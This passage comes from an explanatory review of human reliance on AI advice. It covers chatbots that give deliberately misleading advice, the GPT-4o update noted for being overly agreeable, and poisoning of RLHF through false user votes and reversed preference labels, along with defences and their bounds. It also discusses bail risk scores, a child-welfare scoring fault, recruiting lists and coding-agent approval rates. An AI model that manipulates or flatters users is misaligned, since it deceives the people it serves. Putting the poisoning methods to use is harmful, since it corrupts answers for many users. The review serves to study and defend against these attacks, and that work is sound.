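For factual questions, the evidence doesn't show that deliberately misleading advice is more persuasive than genuine mistakes. Without feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded students 48% of the time. Physicians in the CORA trial gave up a right answer in 35% of the cases where a genuine system mistake contradicted them. But the students' final question was one they felt least sure about, while the physicians were answering questions in their own field. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025),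 by Yu, Chen and colleagues, also found that physicians' accuracy often failed to improve or even fell when the model's list lacked the right diagnosis.

### Protections

Feedback about the correct answer is the protection with the strongest evidence. When Jones and colleagues varied both feedback and the chatbot's record in a further experiment, people again relied more on the chatbot with the better record only if they received feedback. But feedback mainly protects people from an adviser that is wrong throughout. In the first experiment, a chatbot with a good record shifted people's confidence about as far when it argued for a false answer as it did overall. Feedback can therefore help an adviser that earns trust before it misleads. The attacks also lowered the trivia teams' scores even though the teams saw the correct answer after every round.

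Replacing conversation with a bare recommendation might reduce manipulation, since Jones and colleagues found that conversations were substantially more persuasive than static hints. It would probably also make people less likely to accept good advice.

None of these experiments compared participants who were told about the adviser's hidden goal with participants who were not. The consent form for all participants in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues stated that the study involved some deception, but the chatbots still persuaded many of them. A specific warning, such as that the chatbot earns a commission on one product, might work better because people would know which advice to doubt.

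*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested different measures with honest advisers. When users seemed to trust the AI too much, the software gave them arguments against the AI's answer or made them pause. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. A company that owns a hostile adviser would have no reason to include these measures, so a hospital or bank would have to run them in separate software that the company doesn't control.

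Other proposals remain untested. Lu and colleagues suggest guarding the AI most carefully on cases where users feel sure, or planting decoys there to detect attacks. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan and colleagues suggest having software check every citation and statistic in an explanation and mark those it can't verify. This would expose invented evidence, but a real citation can still accompany a wrong answer.

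## Experiments with people who mislead an AI

People can also mislead AI-led systems, by accident or on purpose, through the judgments these systems collect from them. A *label* puts an item in a category, such as "harmful" for a video. A *rating* gives it a score. A *pairwise preference* records which of two answers someone thinks is better. Once a product is in use, its users also supply *live feedback*, such as a thumbs-up.

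Chatbot developers often use pairwise preferences in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). As *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes it, people compare pairs of a model's answers, their choices train a *reward model*, and the reward model guides further training of the chatbot. The reward model gives every answer a score. Under the usual formula, if answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that a rater prefers A is

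e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

If 80% of raters prefer A, its score is about 1.4 (the natural logarithm of 4) higher than B's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this formula assumes all raters judge by the same standard. The scores are the same whether every rater finds A somewhat better but sometimes picks B by mistake, or four fifths of raters want A and the rest want B.

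*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model. It adjusts the chatbot directly so that the preferred answer in each pair becomes more likely.

### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep her deposit. The chatbot wrongly tells her that he never can, and she gives the answer a thumbs-up.

1. The software stores her question, the answer and her vote.
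2. The developer adds this record to votes from many other users.
3. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that answers with a thumbs-up become more likely and answers with a thumbs-down become less likely. It also limits how far the model moves from its previous version.
4. The developer tests the new version and releases it to all users.

The same internal numbers produce all the model's answers, so her vote can slightly change the answer someone gets to a similar question in different words. This lets a model learn a general lesson from a few examples, but a mistake can also spread to other questions.

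### Honest mistakes

The tenant is an honest rater who liked the answer and doesn't know the law. Others are in a hurry and choose whichever answer they read first. Some show a *halo effect*, in which one good quality, such as a confident tone, raises their opinion of everything else about an answer, including its accuracy. Raters may also share a prejudice, for example if most of them find a particular dialect rude.

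Averaging many raters' scores reduces some of these errors but not others. Suppose several raters score an answer from 1 to 7. Each makes an independent error, typically of 1.5 points, and all of them add half a point because the answer is long. Averaging nine scores reduces the typical effect of the independent errors to 0.5 points, and averaging 900 reduces it to 0.05, but the half point for length remains no matter how many raters the developer hires.

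Averaging more ratings doesn't reduce the effect of collusion if the colluders' share stays the same. If 10% of raters agree to give a 7 to an answer that deserves a 3, and the rest give it a 3, the average is 3.4 whether there are ten raters or ten thousand.

Even errors that look like carelessness may not cancel out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined judgments of how harmful various prompts were. The least consistent raters gave significantly lower harm ratings than the most consistent ones, whereas pure noise would have raised their ratings as often as it lowered them. In simulations of small panels, counting only consistent raters changed the majority label on 17 prompts, and counting only inconsistent raters changed it on 11. Consistent raters can still be wrong, for example if they mark all slang as harmful.

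*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a review that found that most major RLHF papers don't report how well their raters agreed. Reporting agreement would help expose hasty rating but not a shared prejudice, because raters who share a prejudice agree with each other. Many of the tests that developers use to evaluate models also rely on people's judgments, so a biased model can pass a test because the people who wrote or scored the test have the same bias.

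### False votes from ordinary users

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied whether a user with no special access could teach a chatbot falsehoods by voting on its answers. The user can choose what to ask and how to vote but can't write the answers. The researchers simulated this user's feedback, mixed it with ordinary feedback, and trained a small open model, Zephyr-7B-beta, on the mix. They checked their findings on another small model, Qwen 2.5-7B.

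In the main tests, 200 of the 2,000 training examples rewarded false or harmful content. The researchers then asked the model new questions, some of which offered a choice between a sound answer and a bad one, and some of which were open-ended.

| What the votes rewarded | Bad answer chosen from two options | Bad content in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about an invented animal | 5% before, 51% or 65% after | The model went back to its original answers |
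| Fake financial news | 34% before, 81% after | The model went back to its original answers |
| Insecure computer code | 53% after | 60% after |

The two figures for the invented animal come from different ways of eliciting the answers that received votes. Training on claims about the animal barely changed the model's general ability. It scored about 60% on a short test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 63% before. A developer who checked only general ability would have had no reason to withhold the model.

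The number of false votes mattered more than their share. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 examples of fake financial news with 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. They suggest that feedback on other subjects doesn't counteract false feedback on financial news. If so, a large crowd of users protects a chatbot from someone who lies about a subject only if enough of them vote on that subject.

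Other results are less alarming. Choosing at random between two options would give the bad answer 50% of the time, so figures of 51% and 53% suggest that the model stopped favoring the sound answer, but not that it started favoring the bad one. The false claims had little effect on answers to open-ended questions, which are closer to how people use chatbots. Even when half of 10,000 training examples were false, the false claims appeared in only 16% of these answers.

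By comparison, when the researchers put falsehoods directly into the training data, as an insider could, the model gave them in 93% of open-ended answers. Limiting users to votes therefore seems to have prevented most of the harm from false claims, but it didn't prevent the insecure code. Hillel and colleagues think insecure code was easier to teach because the model already knew how to write both secure and insecure code, and the votes only had to change which it preferred.

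Most of these results come from a training method designed for thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of responses, the paper reports 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open-ended ones. It describes these effects as comparable to the main method's, but they are much smaller.

The experiment shows what such votes could do to a small model, but the researchers didn't try them in a working product and couldn't test the safeguards that commercial developers may have. Evidence from real systems is mostly about less targeted problems. Users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to post abuse in 2016, and Hillel and colleagues mention the overly agreeable GPT-4o update as an example of the risk of learning from user feedback.

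### Reversed preferences in a fixed dataset

In *offline* training, the developer collects all the comparisons before training the model on them. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study an attacker who reverses some of the recorded choices, so that the answer a rater rejected appears as the one she preferred.

In one test with 50 comparisons from a real dataset, reversing seven of them (14%) put the trained model at a distance of 0.224 from the model trained on honest data. This distance adds up the differences in how likely each model is to give each answer. If the result is an average over questions, as in the definition in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025), the largest possible distance is 2, and the reversals moved about 11% of the probability to different answers.

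The test used a *log-linear* model, which scores answers by adding up weighted features and is much simpler than a full language model. The researchers guaranteed that the attacker could succeed by picking seven comparisons in advance and making her goal the model that reversing those seven would produce. Their algorithms then worked out which seven to reverse. This shows that an attacker can find the right labels when a solution exists, but not that she can produce any model she likes. Reversing the same seven comparisons by accident would have changed the model just as much, because training uses only the labels, not the motives behind them.

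The paper also proves limits on what attackers can do. For a log-linear model, reversing a given comparison always shifts the training update by the same amount, whatever the model has learned so far. To reach her goal exactly, an attacker needs at least

*G* / (2*β*)

reversals. *G* measures how strongly the honest data would pull the model away from her goal, and *β* is a training setting that determines how much each comparison can contribute. If *G* is 20 and *β* is 1, she needs at least ten reversals, and possibly many more. For some goals, no set of reversals within her budget works.

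The effects of honest comparisons add up, so doubling the amount of honest data of the same kind roughly doubles the minimum number of comparisons an attacker must reverse. Yang and colleagues report that Nika and colleagues found a similar result for attackers who add false comparisons instead of reversing existing ones. The number of false comparisons these attackers need grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

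This seems to contradict the finding that 100 false votes still worked among 10,000 others. The likely explanation is that honest data count towards *G* only if they work against the attacker's goal. Feedback about recipes and homework does little to correct a false claim about the stock market. The proofs are therefore more reassuring about subjects that many people rate than about obscure ones.

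### Estimating who is reliable

A developer can defend a system by estimating each rater's reliability. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) did this with Dawid and Skene's method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, and gave a comparison more weight in training when reliable raters agreed on it. One of their datasets contained 10,461 comparisons by 227 people. With their main settings, a three-to-two vote among equally reliable raters counts about 58% as much as a unanimous one.

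The improvement was modest. A version of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on this dataset beat an older GPT-4 model on 46.6% of difficult questions, up from 43.7% without the reliability estimates. On the same test, Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with the estimates than without them. Gains were larger for another training method that was more sensitive to poor data.

The raters with the lowest scores had mostly labelled very few comparisons, so a low score may only mean that the system has too little evidence about that rater. The experiment also did not include deliberate attackers, such as the colluders who can fool the original method.

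In simulations, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) identified nearly all the wrong labels when one answer was clearly better, such as those from a rater clicking on the wrong answer. But no method could undo wrong labels when the two answers were almost equally good. A rater who favours her employer's product only in those cases would therefore be very hard to catch.

### Limiting the damage

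Developers can also limit each person's influence without judging whether she is honest. If the system counts at most five votes from each account, someone who wants to cast 200 false votes needs 40 accounts. A fixed rating scale limits influence too. On a scale from 1 to 7, hostile raters who supply 10% of the ratings can move the average by at most 0.6 points.

This last figure is a simple *certified bound*, a proven limit on the damage an attacker can do within stated rules. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove a bound for reversed preferences in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. Their defence gives each comparison an impact score, which measures how far reversing it would shift the training update. Reversing a comparison doesn't change its score, so the developer can calculate the score even if someone has already reversed the comparison.

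The defence assumes that the attacker reversed at most *K* of the *N* comparisons, and it removes the *K* with the highest scores. Let *S* be the sum of the removed scores and *δ* the highest score that remains. The training update then differs from the update on the complete, honest data by at most

(*S* + *Kδ*)/*N* + *Kδ*/(*N* − *K*)

The left part covers the information lost by removing comparisons, and the right part covers reversed comparisons that remain. If the developer removes 50 of 1,000 comparisons, the removed ones have an average score of 1.5, and the highest remaining score is 1.2, then the bound is 0.135 + 0.063, or about 0.198.

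The proof applies to log-linear models and to attackers who choose their reversals before training starts. The guarantee does not hold if the attacker reverses more than *K* comparisons. The researchers also prove a limit on how far the finished model's answers can drift, under the further assumption that training stays within a limited region.

If the developer removed nothing, 50 reversals could shift the update by at most *S*/*N*, or 0.075 in the example, which is a tighter limit than the bound of 0.198. Removing comparisons is worthwhile only if the ones that remain contain much the same information, making the real loss far smaller than the formula allows. Yang and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't rank defences or predict which will work best against a particular attack.

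They therefore also tested the defence on 160,000 real comparisons, reversing 30% of them as a severe stress test. When they reversed the comparisons with the highest scores, the defence reduced the difference between the resulting model and the honestly trained one from 0.155 to 0.018, where zero means identical. This was an ideal case, because the defence removed exactly the false comparisons. Against a more targeted attack, combining removal with a penalty for moving far from the starting model made the difference 9.3% smaller than the penalty alone did. When an attacker had reversed fewer comparisons, the defence could do more harm than the attack.

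Live feedback gives attackers another advantage, because they can watch how the model changes and adjust their votes. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) prove bounds on the damage such attackers can do, assuming a fixed, small share of the feedback is hostile. In image-classification tests with between 1% and 5% hostile data, none of the attacks they tried exceeded the bound. They also applied the method to a simple reward model trained on human ratings of helpfulness.

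Bose and colleagues calculate bounds for averages and linear classifiers, and leave larger systems that learn from human feedback to future work. Neither their proofs nor those of Yang and colleagues provide a guarantee for a full chatbot.

### Honest minorities

These defences can also suppress honest people who disagree with the majority. Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters recognize a phrase as a slur because it targets their community, while the other 950 think it is harmless. Their votes alone don't distinguish the 50 from colluders. A method that estimates each rater's reliability would mark them as frequently wrong, and might then give their votes less weight on unrelated questions too. A limit on how much 5% of raters can change the model would also apply to them.

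Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has one true preference, although they describe it as a statistical summary, not an objectively correct answer. In the dataset with 227 raters, their method dropped 29% of the comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary voting. In their other dataset, it dropped 32%, also compared with 12%. Many of the dropped comparisons may have been too close to call, but in others, different groups could have wanted different things.

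Removing comparisons with high impact scores has a different drawback. The scores are highest when the two answers differ most, regardless of who rated them. If nobody has tampered with the data, the developer removes only honest comparisons. A group whose needs appear mainly in the removed comparisons would lose much of its influence, even if its members agreed with everyone else.

When raters disagree about a factual question, a developer can check whether the minority is right. For example, she could ask people who know the relevant community whether a phrase is a slur. No such check can settle whether a chatbot should be formal or casual. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* discusses whether developers should aim for the best average result, serve particular groups, personalize the model, or choose a compromise that protects against bad data. A defence that discounts unusual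 raters favours the majority unless the developer has decided otherwise.

### Compared with a person who believes bad advice

If a dishonest colleague convinces a physician that a drug is safe, her own patients bear most of the risk, but a corrupted model can repeat an error to all its users. If false feedback makes one more answer in 1,000 wrong, a chatbot that gives ten million answers a day will get 10,000 more of them wrong. Users who check its advice with a friend may get the same error if the friend uses the same chatbot.

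The physician can also ask her colleague for evidence, but a training program that receives only votes, such as a thumbs-up, has no information about whether a user liked an answer because it was true, because it was flattering, or because she wanted other people to believe it.

On the other hand, a developer can test a model before release and withdraw a bad version for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, while correcting a mistaken belief among thousands of physicians takes much longer. But the developer has to find the error first, and a test of general ability is unlikely to reveal it. She would need to test the model on the subject the attacker chose, and could start with subjects on which a few accounts cast most of the votes.

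## Records of decisions in courts, welfare, hiring and software

Courts, child-welfare agencies, recruiters and programmers use AI advice, and their records show how people treat it when the consequences are real. But in most of these records, nobody has marked which advice was wrong, so researchers have to work that out from randomized trials, accidental faults or later events.

### Pretrial risk scores

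In many American courts, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a promise to return or require a cash deposit, called cash bail. Dozens of jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a formula that uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation.

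Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, report early results from what they believe was the first randomized trial of a pretrial risk score in real cases. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave the judge the score, called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), only if the case number was even. The judge released 705 of 943 people without bail when the PSA was withheld and 705 of 948 when it was provided, about 75% in both groups.

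Who had to pay bail changed slightly, though the totals don't show it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations, including those the judge never saw. They matched in 69.9% of cases when the recommendation was hidden from the judge and 75.5% when it was visible. The PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. When the PSA recommended bail, the judge released people without bail 57% of the time if the recommendation was hidden and 48% of the time if it was visible. The judge therefore rejected nearly half of the visible bail recommendations, which a judge with a strong automation bias would not have done.

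It is harder to say whether the PSA made the judge more accurate. If the judge requires bail from a man who would have stayed out of trouble anyway, that is an error, but no record shows it, because nobody knows what he would have done without bail. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. Randomization offers a way around it when comparing the two groups. Both should contain about the same share of people who would commit no new crime if released. If the judge correctly releases more of them in one group, the judge must be requiring unnecessary bail from fewer of them, even though nobody can count them directly. The counts in Imai and colleagues' paper give these shares of all cases:

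| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Released without bail, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |

With the PSA, the rate of mistaken releases was 1.1 percentage points lower. The rate of correct releases was 0.7 points higher, so the rate of unnecessary bail must have been lower by about as much. The judge's overall error rate was slightly under two points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement in a more careful analysis.

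They also estimated what would have happened if the court had always followed the PSA. It would have required bail unnecessarily from more people than the judge did, and it would have made significantly more errors overall when the outcome was violent crime. The recommendations of Llama 3, a language model given the same information as the PSA, were also too harsh. The judge therefore had good reason to reject many of the PSA's recommendations, although the researchers found no clear evidence that the judge rejected the right ones. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases.

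A Utah trial of the same score, the PSA, found a larger effect on decisions. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 cases from four counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Judges released about 18% of people without bail when they had no PSA and 24% when they had it. The Utah judges were harsher than the PSA's recommendations. When it recommended release, their decisions matched the recommendation in about 20% of cases if they had not seen it and 28% if they had.

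Across all the Utah cases, seeing the recommendation raised agreement with it from about 42% to 48%. The increase was almost the same as in Wisconsin, but in Utah it made decisions more lenient. In both places, some decisions moved toward the recommendation, but most did not change. Whether the change in Utah was an improvement depends on how harmful one considers unnecessary bail compared with a new crime.

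The Utah paper also questions what it means for a risk score to be right. The PSA predicts what will happen if the judge releases someone, but the judge has to decide whether bail would make a difference. If the police would rearrest a man with an addiction whether or not he had to pay bail, a high score is accurate, but a judge who releases him without bail hasn't necessarily made a mistake. A study that counted every rejected high score as algorithm aversion would wrongly include decisions made because bail wouldn't help.

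A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score before deciding on bail. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that the judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released rose only slightly, and the judges drifted back towards their old habits over the following years. This drift is the opposite of the growing dependence that worries critics of automation. However, the study compared outcomes over time without random assignment, so other changes in the state could have contributed to the results.

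*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, concludes that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This may be because judges are averse to algorithms, or because they are sensibly cautious about a score based on only part of the information they have. Caution seems the better explanation in Dane County, where the judge was more accurate than the score on some measures.

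### A fault in a child-welfare score

A software error in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced faulty advice, which no one had identified in the court trials. Call screeners there decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would need a foster home or become the subject of another report. If the foster-care part of the score was 18 or higher, the software marked the case as a mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

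Because of the fault, the software sometimes read a family's recorded history as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what the scores should have been. Their data covered 11,802 reports, from before the tool's introduction to the end of 2017.

The screeners did use the score. The share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%, but they chose different ones. Among cases whose correct score was above the mandatory threshold, they investigated 58% before they had the tool and 71% afterwards.

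Screeners also caught many scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. Among families whose correct score was above the mandatory threshold, they investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was. If the software had caused omission errors, they would have investigated fewer of the families with falsely low scores.

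The evidence on commission errors is weaker. Screeners investigated 66% of all the cases marked as mandatory and 57% of those the software had marked by mistake, so they were somewhat more likely to reject a false mark, even though this required a supervisor's approval. But 57% is still well above the average investigation rate of 45%. Screeners probably investigated some of these families only because of the fault, though families with falsely high scores may also have been at higher risk than average.

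Even a correct score is only a prediction, so a screener who agrees with it may be wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore looked at what happened after social workers visited the families. Among investigated cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that screeners had recognized real problems. But the comparison covers only families the screeners chose to investigate, so it can't show how many children they missed.

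These results count against the claim that people defer to automation whenever it gives an answer. Trained staff with a real workload corrected faulty advice without being warned about it. Expertise alone can't explain why they did so, because expert readers in the breast-screening study missed more cancers when the AI had missed them too.

Unlike most laboratory participants, the screeners had information that the software didn't have. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records and see the history that the software had misread. Many had learned to judge these cases before the score existed, and the county expected them to treat it as one consideration among several. A typical laboratory participant learned the task minutes earlier and is given the same picture or table as the AI, so they can find an error only by repeating the AI's work.

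*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool in another county, describes a procedure that protects this extra information. The details of calls never reached the state's computers, so the tool couldn't use them. In team meetings, staff heard the full account of the call before anyone consulted the score. This gave them a chance to form their own opinion, much like the laboratory designs that make people answer first.

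The Allegheny tool was also far from perfect. According to *Better Together?*, an internal report put its accuracy at 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given a random child whom the agency later removed from home and a random child whom it didn't, the tool would score the first higher 72% of the time. Screeners who know a tool's limits have less reason to defer to it than radiologists have to defer to an AI that is nearly always right.

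De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that screeners followed the score more readily for Black families than for white families. They contrast this with Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was Black. The judges' overrides resemble the selective adherence that officials showed in some experiments.

The study can't show which of the screeners' advantages mattered, because the fault was an accident and every screener had all of those advantages. Staff who join after the tool is introduced may never learn to work without it. Correcting individual cases also didn't necessarily alert anyone that the software was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the information behind each score, although screeners might also have trusted that display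 and stopped opening the original records.

### Recruiters and a recommended list

People can also change an algorithm's effect by choosing when to use it. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and Kaya's employer. For each vacancy, software lists 100 candidates from a database of CVs. Recruiters can look through the list first or skip it and search on their own. Either way, they decide whom to contact.

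The study divided the share of women in the database who were selected for a job by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a ratio below 1 means women were less likely to be selected. The figures cover 27 months.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter alone | 0.813 | 21,695 |
| Algorithm alone (its top recommendations) | 0.699 | 58,765 |
| Recruiter who had looked at the algorithm's list | 0.854 | 37,070 |

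Recruiters took some candidates from the list and then found others by searching. The candidates from the list had a ratio of 0.791, and those found by searching had a ratio of 0.876. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination is "more than the sum of its parts".

That conclusion is doubtful because recruiters decided for each job whether to look at the list, based partly on the industry and how difficult the job seemed. The ratio varies between occupations, from 0.37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care. If recruiters used the list more often for jobs in which they contact many women, the combination would look fairer even if the list had no effect on the recruiters.

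The study's own figures suggest that this happened. On the jobs where recruiters looked at the list, the algorithm's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710. To produce the overall figure of 0.699, the ratio on the skipped jobs must have been roughly 0.68. Recruiters had no part in making these recommendations, so the gap of about 0.03 must come from the jobs or the available candidates. The gap between recruiters with and without the list was only 0.041. (The paper's text gives this gap as 0.063 and calls it statistically significant, but that doesn't match its table.)

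The comparison between recruiters and the algorithm is more convincing, since the algorithm was less balanced than recruiters on every measure of final choices. The algorithm may have learned from a period when recruiters could still see names and photographs, which Jobindex has hidden since 2021. But the ratios don't show whether recruiters or the algorithm chose better, because Jobindex doesn't know whom employers hired, and the ratios compare women and men in the whole database, not only those qualified for the job.

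Complacency could still be a problem in hiring, even though these recruiters kept searching. Kaya and Bogers cite Dell'Acqua's research on what he called "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters performed worse than inexperienced ones when both had a high-quality AI.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

*Coding agents* are programs that edit files, run commands and test software for their users. Many ask for permission before they do anything that could cause damage, so a programmer may have to approve dozens of actions in an hour, while a recruiter sees one list per job.

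Anthropic has published figures for its own agent, Claude Code. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission requests. An engineering post from October 2025 reported that confining the agent to a restricted part of the computer cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that new users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

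Like any approval log, the 93% figure can't separate a good agent from inattentive users. If *g* is the share of proposed actions that are sound, *p* the share of sound actions that users approve, and *q* the share of bad actions that they approve, the approval rate is

*gp* + (1 − *g*)*q*

The records give only the total, which fits many combinations of the three. Three hypothetical users below each receive 1,000 requests and approve 930.

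| User | Bad actions proposed | Sound actions approved | Bad actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything perfectly | 70 | 930 of 930 | 0 of 70 |
| Reads some requests | 200 | 760 of 800 | 170 of 200 |
| Approves at random | 100 | 837 of 900 | 93 of 100 |

Laboratory researchers can measure *p* and *q* separately because they planted the errors. A developer could do something similar by having experts review a random sample of approved actions, or by occasionally inserting a harmless request that an attentive user should refuse. If users approved these inserted requests at the same 93% rate, their approval would be worthless as a safety check.

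Experienced users seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it, which could be a sensible use of their attention. But they may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder work. People who reach 750 sessions are a selected group, since those who disliked the agent or had bad accidents with it probably stopped earlier. An interruption can also come too late, for example after the agent has deleted a file.

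Reducing the number of requests could make users more attentive to those that remain, but it also makes the approval rate harder to interpret. If software removes only the most routine requests, a larger share of the rest should be for bad actions, and the approval rate should fall. If it stays at 93%, users might not be paying attention, although the rate would also stay high if the agent had improved in the meantime.

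### Human-led on paper

A practical way to tell whether a person or an AI is leading is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. A coding agent that waits for permission stops, so it is human-led. If the user turns on automatic approval, the agent continues without her, so it becomes AI-led and she becomes its supervisor.

A high rate of agreement with an AI's recommendations isn't enough to show that the AI is leading in practice. The Dane County judge agreed with the recommendation nearly as often when it was hidden as when it was visible, so an auditor who saw only the rate for visible recommendations could have overestimated the score's influence. To tell whether a person is leading, one has to know how often a different recommendation would have changed the outcome. If it nearly always would have, whatever the person knew about the case, the system is AI-led in practice.

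By this standard, the judges and call screeners were clearly leading. The standard is harder to apply to a coding agent because hiding its recommendation would leave the user with nothing to decide on. Developers would have to vary what the agent proposes instead, which is another reason to insert test requests.

In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. European data-protection law generally gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score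 led banks to refuse a loan almost every time.

The ruling depends on what the bank does with the score, not just on who has the formal right to decide. A company therefore can't escape the rule just by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. The Court was also concerned about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank counted as having made a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how the score worked, but not from the agency, which did.

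The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and it didn't require proof that the bank would have decided differently without the score. A loan officer who studied each applicant's accounts might have refused nearly all the same people. She could still be leading under the test of changing the recommendation, but her decisions would look like the bank's to an outsider. The legal test is easier to apply because a court can compare scores with outcomes, whereas proving what someone would have done if the score had been different usually takes an experiment.

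Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses the problem through system design. A provider could meet its requirements on oversight and automation bias and still sell to an employer whose staff approve everything. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, SCHUFA is the more useful guide to whether a person is really making the decision.

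### Use that changes over time

Whether a person leads the decision can also change even if the system and its rules stay the same, as when Kentucky's judges returned to their old habits. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

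They separate four effects. The *immediate* effect is what happens the first time someone receives help. The *habituation* effect is how much that effect changes once she is used to the help. The *global* effect is the sum of these two, the difference between always having help and never having it. The *skilling* effect is how past help changes her performance once the help is taken away.

Suppose judges are right in 70% of cases if they have never had a score, 75% when they first see one, and 72% once they are used to it. If the court then takes the score away, they are right in only 66%, because they have lost practice. The immediate effect, which a short trial would measure, is +5 points. Habituation is −3, the global effect is +2 and the skilling effect is −4.

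A longer trial could be even more misleading if the same judges alternated between cases with and without the score. Once the judges were used to the score, the trial would compare 72% with 66% and show a benefit of six points, assuming that alternating had the same effects as constant use. But a court that adopted the score would gain only two points, because the other four would come from the score having made the judges worse without it.

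In the Dane County trial, the judge saw the PSA in some cases and not in others. Imai and colleagues tested whether seeing it affected the judge's later decisions and found no evidence that it did, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect an effect. Wang and Baiocchi recommend giving some decision-makers the tool throughout a trial, giving others no tool, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times. Researchers could then check whether people who stop using the tool still have the skill to catch its mistakes.

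## Investigations of accidents and failures

Court and welfare records cover thousands of decisions, but they rarely show what a particular person was looking at when she made a mistake. Investigators of a single failure can sometimes learn this from video, software logs and interviews.

### A test car and its supervisor

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own software, which did all the driving on a mapped route. An employee in the driver's seat, called the operator, had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car kept driving unless she intervened, so the system was AI-led and she supervised it.

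The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from data recorded by the car and footage from a camera that faced the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
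| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts that she will stay out of the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
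| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | Steers left |

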